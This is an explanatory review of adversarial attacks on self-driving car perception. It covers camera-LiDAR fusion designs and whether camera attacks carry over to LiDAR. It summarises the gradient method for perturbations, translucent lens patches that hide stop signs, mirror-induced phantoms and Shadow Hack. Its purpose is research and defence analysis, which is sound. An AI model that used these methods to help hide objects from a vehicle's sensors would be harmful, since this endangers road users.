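# Adversarial attacks that pass from camera to LiDAR perception in self-driving cars

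## How do cameras and LiDAR together let a car detect objects?

An adversarial attack on a self-driving car deliberately changes what the car's sensors record, or the scene in front of them, to make the car's software misread the road. Researchers first developed these attacks against cameras because image-recognition models were the first models they learned to fool. Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR (light detection and ranging), a laser scanner that measures distance, partly on the assumption that attacks that fool a camera won't affect a laser. How far that assumption holds depends largely on how the software combines the two sensors, so this section begins with how detection works when there is no attack.

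Companies use different sensors. Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, LiDAR and radar, and the company describes the LiDAR and radar on its sixth-generation system as backup for when a camera's view is limited (Waymo, 2026). Tesla uses only cameras, and Elon Musk called LiDAR "a fool's errand" in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). Radar measures speed well and works through rain and fog, but it produces a coarse picture, and most research detectors that combine sensors use only cameras and LiDAR.

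### What each sensor records

A camera passively collects light and outputs a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. None of these numbers measures distance. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), includes the relation that explains why distance is hard to recover, $d = fH/h$, where $d$ is the distance to an object, $H$ its real height, $h$ its height in the image and $f$ the camera's focal length. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall and 25 metres away is 68 pixels tall in the image, and so is a child half as tall at half the distance. Software has to use context to tell them apart, and distances estimated from images have large errors.

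A LiDAR fires near-infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. In the notation of *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a surface whose echo arrives after a delay $\Delta t$ is at distance $d = c\,\Delta t/2$. Light travels at speed $c$, and halving the product allows for the pulse's trip out and back. An echo from 25 metres away returns after about 167 nanoseconds. The distance and the direction of the beam together give one point in space. A full sweep, which takes a rotating unit 50 to 100 milliseconds, produces a point cloud, which is a list of entries $(x, y, z, r)$ containing three coordinates and the intensity of the returned light. Intensity varies with the reflectivity of the surface, its distance and the angle at which the beam hits it.

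Painting a wall can transform its camera image without changing the distances LiDAR measures, though it may change the intensity of the reflections LiDAR records. This is the main physical reason for carrying both sensors. They are not fully independent, however, because both work with light. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates both cameras and LiDAR as poor in fog, but gives LiDAR the advantage in rain and at night.

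### One pedestrian, from both sensors to a box

*PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a pedestrian and a pole, both 25 metres from the car, are easy to tell apart in the photograph but look almost the same in the point cloud. This is because a scanner that spreads 32 beams evenly over 40 degrees leaves more than half a metre between neighbouring beams at that distance, so only about three rows of points land on an adult.

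A neural network converts the camera image into learned features, which are numbers that represent edges and textures in the early layers and limbs and outlines in the later ones. The network uses these features to propose rectangles in the image, each with a class label and a confidence score. A pedestrian might be labeled "person, 0.9", with a tight rectangle but only a rough estimate of distance.

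A LiDAR-only detector commonly sorts the points into small cubes or columns, computes features for each, and searches the resulting top-down map, called the bird's-eye view, for objects. For each object it outputs a class, a score and a 3D box defined by its centre coordinates, length, width, height and heading angle. The pedestrian's position is accurate, but the class is uncertain because three rows of points fit a signpost about as well, so the score might be 0.4.

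The car's software discards detections that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.4 never reaches the software that plans the car's path. A fused detector uses both the image and the point cloud, so it can take an object's label from the image and its position from the point cloud. *SARFusion* (2026) gives the same reason for present-day designs: cameras leave depth ambiguous, and LiDAR points are sparse at long range and carry little information about appearance.

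### Where the two streams meet

Designers can merge camera and LiDAR data at three points, and their choice determines how far the system processes a wrong camera signal before combining it with correct LiDAR data.

Data-level fusion, also called early fusion, attaches image information to the LiDAR points before the detector runs. In the method of Vora and colleagues, a network first gives every pixel a score for each class. The software then projects each LiDAR point into the image, reads the scores at that pixel and appends them to the point. With four classes, a point of four numbers becomes a point of eight. An ordinary LiDAR detector takes the enlarged points as input. An older data-level design, Frustum PointNet, first draws a rectangle around each object it finds in the image and then searches only the wedge of space behind that rectangle. Vora and colleagues note that this puts an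 upper bound on recall, because if the image network misses a pedestrian, the system never searches the points on that person.

Feature-level fusion encodes each sensor's data with a separate network, then merges the learned features. The standard example is *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022). The LiDAR features flatten easily into a bird's-eye map. The camera features have no depth, so for each one a network predicts a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. The software then spreads the feature along its line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. Six cameras produce about two million such feature points per frame, which the software pools into a grid on the ground to form the camera map. It stacks this map on the LiDAR map, and further network layers blend the two, so the resulting detections can't be attributed to either sensor alone.

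Wei and colleagues call feature-level fusion the most widely used kind. Newer variants replace the common map with "object queries", slots for possible objects that gather evidence from both sensors. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these variants and points out that an encoder given a bad image still produces features of the expected shape, which the fusion layers still use. Commercial systems are harder to classify, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar inputs over time and outputs both objects and learned features, which sounds closest to feature-level fusion.

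Decision-level fusion, or late fusion, runs a complete camera detector and a complete LiDAR detector, then merges their lists of detections. *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) trains a small network to rescore candidate boxes from any 2D detector and any 3D detector by how well they agree in geometry and class. A simpler rule projects each 3D box into the image and matches it to a camera box if the two overlap enough. Because the detectors run separately, camera data cannot change a LiDAR detection before the merge. If only the LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian, the car still brakes under a rule that accepts either detector's report, but not under one that requires both.

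Wei and colleagues write all of this with three functions. $E$ encodes features, $H$ decodes them into detections, and $G$ performs the fusion. Only the position of $G$ changes. Below, $D_c$ is the camera's data, $D_l$ is the LiDAR's data, and $Z$ is the final output.

| Fusion level | Order of steps | What a wrong camera signal can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data-level | $Z = H(E(G(D_c, D_l)))$ | the input to the LiDAR detector |
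| Feature-level | $Z = H(G(E(D_c), E(D_l)))$ | the shared features behind every detection |
| Decision-level | $Z = G(H(E(D_c)), H(E(D_l)))$ | only the final merging of finished detections |

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Some place the method of Vora and colleagues between data and feature level, since class scores are already processed data. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) recognise only two main strategies in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception. Their formula for "early" fusion joins learned features, which Wei and colleagues would count as feature-level. It is therefore worth checking the architecture when a study reports a successful attack on "early fusion".

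### How researchers score a detector

Researchers usually judge a detection by comparing the predicted box with one that a person drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres wide and the predicted box is 20 centimetres too far to one side but otherwise perfect, the IoU is 0.5.

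Average precision combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the score threshold raises recall but tends to lower precision, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean of average precision over all object classes is called mAP and ranges from 0 to 1. Mao and colleagues warn that the measure penalises missing a distant car about as much as missing one right in front of the bumper, although the nearby miss matters more to a passenger.

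Most of the results come from two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI, from 2012, has 7,481 training samples and 7,518 test samples of front-view images with matching point clouds, recorded in Germany by day and in good weather. The larger nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Singapore and the United States, some of them at night or in rain, recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. Scores on the two datasets can't be converted into each other, because KITTI counts a detection as correct when the IoU passes a threshold, while nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres.

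On nuScenes in 2022, Liu and colleagues reported a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.702 for their fused detector, compared with 0.603 for the best LiDAR-only detector they tested against and 0.451 for the best camera-only one. Newer models have since replaced these, but Thai and colleagues still tested on nuScenes in September 2026. In older results, camera data improved detection of pedestrians, bicycles and traffic cones more than detection of cars. When Vora and colleagues added image scores to a LiDAR detector, average precision on nuScenes rose by 0.019 for cars, 0.093 for pedestrians, 0.101 for bicycles and 0.168 for traffic cones.

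Attack studies also report the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error. Studies define that error differently. One might count every frame in which the pedestrian's score falls below the threshold, while another might count only the runs in which a simulated car hits something. A success rate also means little without the rate at which the detector misses the same object when there is no attack.

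### How an attacker finds a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a sensor's input, or to the scene it observes, chosen to make a perception model err. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to a printed or attached area on an object, the road or a lens. Unlike dirt or glare, an attacker chooses these changes deliberately, using a method taken directly from the way engineers train neural networks.

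Training computes how the error changes with each weight in the network and nudges the weights downhill. An attacker leaves the weights alone and nudges the input. Let $x$ be the image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $s(x+\delta)$ the highest score among the candidate boxes that cover the pedestrian. Each step is then

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k - \eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\, s(x+\delta_k)\big)$$

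The gradient $\nabla_{\delta}\,s$ gives, for each pixel, how much the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Subtracting the gradient, scaled by a step size $\eta$, lowers the score. The operator $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ limits the result so that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, which keeps some perturbations too faint for people to notice. After enough repetitions, the score may drop below the threshold, and the detector then fails to report a pedestrian who is still clearly visible in the image. For a patch, the attacker allows $\delta$ to be large but sets it to zero outside the patch, and averages the score over many simulated views because a real object appears at changing distances and angles.

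The same method works on point clouds, except that $\delta$ shifts points in space instead of brightening pixels. In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) write the attacker's objective as $L = L_{adv} + \lambda L_{per}$, where $L_{adv}$ measures how well the attack fools the detector, $L_{per}$ measures how much the points have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They count a detection only if its score and its IoU with the true box both pass a threshold, so an attacker can succeed by lowering the score or by moving the predicted box off the object.

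All this assumes that the attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. An attacker who sees the outputs can estimate the gradient by trial and error. One who sees nothing has to build the perturbation against a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Commercial cars are closer to the black-box case, so a white-box result is better read as a measure of the model's weakness than as a prediction of what an outsider could do to it.

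### What engineers expect from a second sensor

Guesmi and Shafique say fusion is based on the assumption that at least one sensor provides reliable information under most conditions. Supporters of redundancy go further. The strongest version of their claim is that camera and LiDAR perception fail for different reasons, so they almost never miss the same object at the same moment, and that when one fails, the other's correct output still reaches the braking software.

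*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the most careful argument for redundant sensing. Its design uses three subsystems, built independently on different technologies, and decides by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If their errors are close to independent, testing each subsystem on about $10^5$ examples can replace testing the whole system on about $10^9$. Fog, rain and snow impair both cameras and LiDAR, but the paper argues that the two don't miss the same object because their errors differ in kind. The camera pipeline misses an object, while the LiDAR records a ghost, which is an echo from particles in the air.

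That answer is probably too simple. SARFusion lists incomplete echoes among LiDAR's faults, and an object that returns no echo is a miss. Thai and colleagues ran an existing fused detector on KITTI images and point clouds with simulated corruption, and its average precision for cars fell from 0.859 to 0.346 in simulated snow. This result shows that a car with two working sensors can still detect objects badly, but it cannot show whether the answer is right, because average precision does not separate misses from ghosts.

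The driving-technology company Mobileye bases its safety case on running two separate subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using LiDAR and radar. It claims that the chance of both missing a critical object is the product of their separate chances. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which each sensor contributes some elements to a single model of the surroundings, and calls those sensors complementary rather than redundant. Mobileye sells the design it argues for, but the distinction is sound. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) makes the same distinction, using the example of mud on the front camera. Software designed to need every sensor will probably misread the road when one sensor fails, even if the others still work. In Weast's view, a single fused channel gives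 overlapping coverage but no independence.

The people who state the redundancy assumption most strongly would not extend it to data-level or feature-level fusion, which most research detectors use. Even for separate subsystems, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) stresses that redundancy reduces the amount of test data needed only if the subsystems' failures are statistically independent.

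Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple sensor types indispensable because they provide redundancy that no single sensor could. It also describes an independent onboard layer that checks every planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Two hundred million miles is serious evidence about rain, glare and road grime, but much weaker evidence about sabotage. The other arguments, which cite fog, mud and stray reflections, have the same limitation because nobody chose these conditions for their effect on the software, as would an attacker, who can target the step that combines camera and LiDAR data. Khan and colleagues found that most published attacks still target one sensor at a time, which leaves that step the least examined part of the system.

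## What does it mean for an attack to pass from camera to LiDAR?

Researchers often call attacks on both sensors "cross-modal" or "cross-modality", because the field calls each kind of sensor data a modality. The label covers four different claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the others. If a printed pattern could make a LiDAR-only detector fail, a second sensor would protect a car much less than engineers expect. If the pattern only disrupts software that combines camera and LiDAR data, the LiDAR data are still good, and a different design could use them.

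At least one paper, *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), uses "cross-modality" differently, to mean that the attacker disturbs a LiDAR with electromagnetic interference instead of light. In tests on five commercial LiDARs, the interference variously distorted the point cloud, removed points, added false ones or shut the unit down. The attack doesn't involve a camera, so the result isn't evidence about whether camera attacks carry over to LiDAR.

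### Four claims under one name

In the strict sense, transfer means that an attacker designs a perturbation using only images and an image detector, and a LiDAR-only detector then fails on the same object.

In an attack that passes from camera to LiDAR, a perturbation enters through the camera and corrupts the output of a fused detector, even though the LiDAR point cloud is correct. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked fused detectors this way. They chose the camera because it is the cheaper sensor to attack, though people consider it the less important input to fusion. An attack can also enter through the LiDAR. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the "frustum attack", which sends the LiDAR false echoes that are consistent with the camera image. It compromised both LiDAR-only and fused detectors.

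In a joint attack, the attacker designs one object from the start to fool camera and LiDAR perception at the same time. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by reshaping ordinary objects such as traffic cones. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) also uses a single object to attack both inputs, but adds an adversarial texture.

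A coordinated attack uses a separate perturbation for each sensor, such as stickers for the camera and laser pulses for the LiDAR. Cao and colleagues rejected this approach because it costs more, is easier to notice and needs precise synchronisation. In an earlier digital version, researchers put a flat sticker in the image and shifted individual points in the point cloud. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* objects that a real LiDAR may never produce such shifts, and that the two changes need not be consistent with each other.

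In the table below, $w$ is the original scene, $I(w)$ is the camera's image of it and $P(w)$ is the LiDAR's point cloud. A prime marks a scene that the attacker has altered. In a coordinated attack, the camera and the LiDAR respond to different alterations, $w_c$ and $w_l$.

| Claim | Attacker designs against | Data in the decisive test | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | a camera detector only | $P(w')$ | a LiDAR-only detector |
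| Propagation | a fused detector or its camera part | $I(w')$ with $P(w)$ | a fused detector |
| Joint attack | camera and LiDAR perception | $I(w')$ with $P(w')$ | both kinds of perception, in the same frame |
| Coordinated attack | each sensor separately | $I(w_c)$ with $P(w_l)$ | both kinds of perception, in the same frame |

### Experiments that would tell them apart

When a fused detector misses an altered object, the miss alone does not show whether the attack came through the camera or through both sensors. Experimenters can find out by swapping inputs. They record the object in its plain and altered forms at the same spot, then run the detector on all four pairings of image and point cloud. Suppose the detector misses the object 5% of the time when both inputs are plain, 75% when only the image is altered, 8% when only the point cloud is altered and 80% when both are. Nearly all of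 the effect came through the camera, so this is propagation even if the attacker intended a joint attack.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues counted a joint attack on separate detectors as a success only when both the camera and LiDAR models missed the object, so that no rule for merging the two lists of detections could recover it. This standard is suitably strict, and a coordinated attack has to meet it too. Experimenters should also run each half of the attack alone, because if the laser pulses do as well without the stickers, the coordination adds nothing.

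Transfer needs the most careful controls. The attacker has to freeze the design before seeing any LiDAR data or any score from a model that uses it. The experimenters then need a real LiDAR, a LiDAR-only detector and a comparison object with an ordinary picture printed on the same material. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether a positive result came from the pattern or from the glossy vinyl it was printed on. If the vinyl were the cause, an advertisement printed on it would do the same damage, which would be a safety problem but not transfer.

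### Why a repainted surface barely changes the point cloud

Visible colour does not affect the direction of a laser beam or the delay of its echo, so new paint does not change a LiDAR point's coordinates. A vinyl sheet brings the surface closer by perhaps a fifth of a millimetre. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) simulate a LiDAR with about two centimetres of random distance error, a hundred times the shift from the vinyl.

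That leaves intensity. If $s$ is a LiDAR-only detector's score for the object and $r_i$ is the intensity of point $i$, then for small changes

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial r_i}\,\Delta r_i$$

where the sum runs over the points that land on the painted area. An attacker working only on images follows the gradient for pixels and never computes $\partial s/\partial r_i$, so whatever intensity changes the paint causes are not aimed at anything. Some terms raise the score, others lower it, and they will tend to cancel unless the whole surface becomes brighter or darker at once.

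A patch also gives an attacker few LiDAR points to work with. The 32-beam scanner described earlier places about two rows of points on a patch one metre tall and 25 metres away. Each laser spot is typically centimetres wide at that distance, so it averages over the fine detail that many image patches depend on.

The importance of intensity varies by detector. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs to the LiDAR model in an early version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The software computes eight numbers for each cell of its top-down map, two of which are intensities. The other six describe the height and number of the points, the cell's position and whether it is empty, so new paint doesn't change them if it still returns an echo. The same paper argues that image-based attacks "may have limited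 effects" on LiDAR detection, and the 2021 paper says that stickers and paint barely affect the point cloud. Both make good arguments from physics, but neither paper tested an image patch on a LiDAR detector.

### Where the physical barrier has gaps

Changing an object's shape is the main way to affect both sensors, because a dent or bulge moves LiDAR points and also alters camera pixels. In 2021, Cao and colleagues reshaped an object without changing its colour, since altered colours would make it more conspicuous and harder to print accurately.

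Another gap is near-infrared reflectance. According to Jin and colleagues, most commercial LiDARs that time their echoes use a wavelength of 905 nanometres, which people cannot see. Two surfaces that look equally black may therefore reflect the laser quite differently. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports that a scanner recorded almost no points where objects were covered with a black cloth that absorbs more than 95% of near-infrared light. Losing points can matter even if the neural network is not fooled. Apollo 2.0, the version that Cao and colleagues attacked in their 2019 paper, discarded any candidate object with three points or fewer.

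DisorientLiDAR attacks localisation, the software that works out where the car is, so it does not show that a detector would miss a covered object. Its designers also picked the cloth for its infrared properties, which an attacker working only with images would have no reason to consider. Smaller changes in intensity probably deserve more attention than they have had. *Mirage* (2026), an attack that hides a trigger in a LiDAR detector's training data, optimises the positions of the trigger's points but keeps their intensities fixed.

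Mirrors can remove points or put them in the wrong place. If a mirror deflects a pulse so that no echo comes back, the LiDAR records empty space. If the pulse bounces off the mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, the LiDAR assumes that it travelled in a straight line. *Seeing is Deceiving* gives the resulting distance as

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

where $d_{LM}$ is the distance from LiDAR to mirror and $d_{MS}$ the distance from mirror to object. With a mirror 8 metres away and an object 5 metres from the mirror, a phantom appears 13 metres away in the direction of the mirror. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, point out that such a phantom consists of genuine measurements of the sensor's own pulses, so defences that look for foreign signals find nothing. The one trace in the signal is that the phantom is dimmer than a direct view of the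 object would be. Light meets the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light returns $\rho^2$ of the power, or 81% if $\rho$ is 0.9.

Transparent materials can affect the two sensors differently. *Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, includes clear glass and infrared cut filters among the materials that LiDAR has trouble measuring. An infrared cut filter passes visible light and blocks infrared, so a camera can see through it but an infrared laser can't pass. This is nearly the reverse of a printed patch, which strongly affects the camera and hardly affects the LiDAR.

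The remaining gap is anything that covers both sensors, such as a shared dirty window. Light for both then passes through the same material, although the material may affect visible and near-infrared light differently.

### Four objects put to the test

If a camera detector misses a van with an adversarial patch printed on its side, that is an ordinary camera attack. If a fused detector misses the van while a LiDAR-only detector still finds it in the same point cloud, the attack has propagated. The attack has transferred only if the LiDAR-only detector also misses the van, and does so more often than when the van carries an ordinary picture. Mounting the patch on a board that sticks out from the van would make the result harder to interpret, because the board's shape would also change the point cloud.

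An oddly shaped box can be evidence for different claims, depending on how its designers made it. In 2019 Cao and colleagues optimised a box's shape against Apollo's LiDAR perception alone, 3D-printed it and drove a car past. The software missed it in all 36 frames but detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18. This was an attack on LiDAR, and the test does not show whether the shape would also have fooled a camera detector, because the researchers did not run one, although a dashboard camera filmed the drive.

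In the 2021 paper, the researchers designed objects to attack both sensors, so these are candidates for a joint attack. The full-size road test covered only LiDAR, because the researchers lost access to the car. The LiDAR model detected their printed cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain cube in 84 of 99. These results can't establish a joint attack without matching camera results, which the researchers had to obtain from other experiments.

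A mirror sheet lying on the road leaves a gap in the point cloud, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that LiDAR-only detectors could mistake this gap for a car. They designed the sheet to target LiDAR, so the attack did not pass from camera to LiDAR. It would become a joint attack if someone designed the sheet to fool a camera detector as well. Mirrors are still among the more plausible routes to strict transfer, because visible light and laser light obey the same law of reflection. A mirror arranged purely for its effect on a camera will also redirect laser pulses.

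A film over a sensor window is the hardest case to classify because the answer depends on which sensor it covers. A film over only the camera is a camera attack, though its effect may propagate through a fused detector, while a film over only the LiDAR attacks just that sensor. A film that covers both could be a joint attack, or a transfer if the attacker chose its pattern using only images. The laser crosses the film twice, going out and coming back, so a film that passes 90% of near-infrared light reduces the echo to 81% of its original strength. A thin film delays the pulse far too little to shift a point noticeably. It would mainly dim the point cloud and remove points whose echoes become too weak to register. There appears to be no published test of an adversarial film on a LiDAR window. The closest evidence comes from infrared cut filters, which Kobayashi and colleagues considered as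 materials to place on the road.

### The missing test of strict transfer

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested transfer in the strict sense, where an attack designed using only images is tried on a LiDAR-only detector. Companies may have run such tests privately. The LiDAR literature contains many results on "transfer", but the word usually means that an attack on one LiDAR detector also works on another. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) measures this for adversarial shapes, and *Mirage* measures it for its hidden trigger.

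Li and colleagues came closest to a strict test with a comparison in simulation. They inserted a computer-generated pedestrian into 50 moments from nuScenes, 5 to 15 metres in front of the car, and viewed it from four sides. A language model repeatedly edited the text prompts that controlled the pedestrian's shape and appearance, and kept the edits that made detection worse. The language model was given only a camera detector's scores in one version of the experiment, and only a fused detector's scores in another.

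| How the pedestrian was made | Missed by camera detector | Missed by fused detector |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial edits | 5% | 20% |
| Random edits | 14% | 35% |
| Edits guided by the camera detector | 78% | 23% |
| Edits guided by the fused detector | 15% | 87% |

Edits guided by the camera detector made that detector miss the pedestrian most of the time, but they raised the fused detector's misses by only three percentage points, about as much as the results varied from one moment to another. Random edits raised the fused detector's misses more. Edits guided by the fused detector's own scores made it miss the pedestrian 87% of the time, so the weak effect of the camera-guided edits can't be explained by the fused detector simply being hard to fool.

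The victim detector also used camera images, and the edits could change the pedestrian's shape, so this was not a strict test. Both should have helped the attack transfer, but it barely did. Strong transfer from images to a LiDAR-only detector therefore seems unlikely, at least for attacks of this kind. However, this result comes from one fused detector, and others may rely more heavily on the camera.

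The simulation traced laser beams to the pedestrian's surface and added distance errors, but the paper describes no model of how clothing reflects near-infrared light. A perturbation that changes only colour can affect the point cloud only through that reflection, so finding out whether it does will take a test with a printed pattern and a real LiDAR.

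## What have translucent and invisible attacks on single sensors shown?

No one has yet tested a real LiDAR on a pattern designed using only images, so the closest evidence about attacks crossing between sensors comes from attacks on single sensors. Researchers call many of these attacks "invisible", a word they use in three ways: people may not notice the attack, the detector may miss an object that its sensor recorded, or the sensor may not record something that is physically there.

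An attack can be invisible to a person, a sensor or a detector and still be obvious to the others. Anyone can see a mirror lying flat on the road, for example, but a LiDAR may record nothing there. Whether people notice an attack depends on visible light and on what they expect to find on a road. Whether a sensor registers it depends on physics at the sensor's wavelength, and whether a detector misses it depends on the patterns its network learned in training.

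Li, Schmidt and Kolter put a mostly see-through sticker, meant to go unnoticed, on a camera lens (*Adversarial camera stickers*, 2019). Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues used a similar pattern to make a detector miss stop signs that any driver could see (*The Translucent Patch*, 2021). Shadow Hack, the mirror-sheet attack by Kobayashi and colleagues, relies on a material that the LiDAR does not register. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues used a reflective panel that a LiDAR records very clearly but that people would take for an ordinary car sticker (*MOBA*, 2026). Perspective-shift attacks, which cover a sensor with a light-bending film, also rely on people not noticing. In the title of Cao and colleagues' *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), "invisible" means that detectors missed objects that both sensors had recorded.

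### A pattern on the camera lens

Most physical attacks on cameras alter an object, so an attacker who wants to hide ten stop signs needs ten patches. A patch on the lens affects every image the camera takes, so a single one could hide every stop sign the car passes. However, the attacker needs access to the camera, which Zolfi and colleagues suggest could be gained through the supply chain, among other ways.

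Li, Schmidt and Kolter attacked an image classifier, which gives a single label to a whole picture. A detector is harder to attack because it scores thousands of candidate boxes in each frame, and the attacker has to suppress every box that covers the target object.

The optics limit what a lens patch can do. A camera focused on the road can't also focus on its own lens, so a dot on the glass appears in the image as a soft smudge. Nobody can line up a printed pattern with individual pixels either, which rules out the fine pixel-by-pixel changes that the gradient method normally produces. Zolfi and colleagues therefore limited themselves to a handful of blurred ovals and modelled the effect of the patch on each pixel as

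$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\gamma$$

where $x$ is the pixel's original colour, $\gamma$ is the colour of the oval and $\alpha$ is its opacity, from 0 (clear) to 1 (solid). In the main experiment, the opacity was 0.4 at the centre of each oval and faded to 0.04 at the edge. A white pixel behind the centre of a pure red oval turns pale pink, and the detail behind it keeps 60% of its contrast.

Eight numbers describe each oval: two for its position, one for its size, two for its slant and three for its colour. A patch with eight ovals gives the attacker 64 numbers to adjust, compared with 921,600 for changing every pixel of a 640 by 480 image.

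The attacker adjusts those numbers to hide one class of object while sparing the others. Apart from a small term that keeps the colours printable, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = w_1\, s_{\text{stop}} + w_2\, \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{stop}} + w_3\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c \neq \text{stop}} \left| s_c^{\text{clean}} - s_c^{\text{patch}} \right|$$

Here $s_{\text{stop}}$ is the detector's score for the stop sign, and $\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{stop}}$ is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Lowering them hides the sign or misplaces its box. The sum measures how much the patch changes the scores of other classes, such as pedestrians and cars, where $M$ is the number of classes. Without this term, the easiest solution would be to blind the camera. Zolfi and colleagues put 89% of the weight on hiding stop signs and 10% on preserving the scores of other classes.

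They designed the patch against YOLOv5, a camera detector released in 2020, and tested it on images from a separate dataset. Adding the patch digitally lowered average precision from 0.952 to 0.527 for stop signs and from 1 to 0.827 for the other classes. The starting score of 1 is artificial because the researchers used the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answers.

Stronger patches hid more stop signs but also interfered more with the detection of other objects. Raising the opacity to 0.9 lowered average precision to 0.366 for stop signs and 0.705 for other classes, and made the patch easier for people to see. With only three ovals at the original opacity, average precision for stop signs stayed at 0.912, so the attack had little effect.

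For the physical test, the researchers attached printed patches to a camera and used it to film driving videos playing on a computer screen. They also tried randomly arranged ovals and plain coloured film.

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

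Almost half of the patch's effect on stop signs came from having ovals on the lens, whether or not they were optimised. Optimising them added about 22 percentage points for stop signs and about 2 for other objects, so the patch was selective. However, it still made the detector miss a fifth of the other objects. The plain films hid far more stop signs because they made the camera nearly useless.

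A miss rate of 42% could be dangerous even though a car gets many looks at each sign as it approaches. Zolfi and colleagues noticed that in most scenes the detector found the sign only very late, which would leave little time to brake. However, the laboratory test used a flat screen, which has no glare, changing daylight or real depth. The numbers also do not carry over to current detectors.

The researchers tested plain coloured films on a Tesla Model X. Cyan film made the car display a red traffic light as green, and red film made it miss a stop sign. They did not test the optimised patch on the car, so these tests do not show whether a selective attack would work on it.

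The patch transferred to two camera detectors that the researchers had not used to design it. Average precision for stop signs fell from 0.815 to 0.574 on YOLOv2 and from 0.943 to 0.545 on Faster R-CNN. These results show transfer only between models that use the same kind of sensor.

Stop signs are also a poor target for testing what LiDAR would add. Neither KITTI nor nuScenes scores detectors on them, and a stop sign's meaning comes mostly from its colour and lettering. LiDAR is good at finding objects such as cars and pedestrians, which this patch was meant not to affect. A patch designed to hide pedestrians would be a much better test of whether a second sensor helps.

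The term $\alpha\gamma$ in the blending equation represents coloured light that the patch adds to the image, and it has no counterpart in a LiDAR. The ovals would mainly dim the echoes if placed over a LiDAR window, as any other thin film would.

### An empty patch of road that becomes a car

A solid object stops laser pulses from reaching the road behind it, which leaves a "shadow" with no points. On a flat road, an object of height $H$ at distance $d$ casts a shadow of length

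$$\ell = \frac{dH}{h-H}$$

where $h$ is the height of the LiDAR and is greater than $H$. A box half as high as the LiDAR and 10 metres away hides the next 10 metres of road. Detectors don't report shadows, but a network that trains on thousands of cars with shadows behind them can learn to treat a shadow as evidence of a car.

A LiDAR-only detector trained on the KITTI dataset's labels gets credit for reporting some cars where there are almost no LiDAR points. Kobayashi and colleagues counted the points inside annotators' boxes around 28,242 cars. About a tenth of the boxes, 2,820, contained ten points or fewer, and 332 contained none. This is probably because the annotators looked at camera images alongside the point clouds and were told to label even cars that were hidden from view.

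This is an indirect way for camera data to influence a LiDAR-only detector. The detector never receives an image, but images helped determine what it learned. A LiDAR-only detector may therefore not be fully independent of camera data, although this influence isn't an adversarial attack.

Shadow Hack deliberately creates an empty patch. The researchers modelled this false shadow as a trapezoid, because real shadows widen with distance, and used simulated LiDAR scans to find dimensions that would make a detector report a car. The attack is black-box because it needed the detector's outputs but not its weights.

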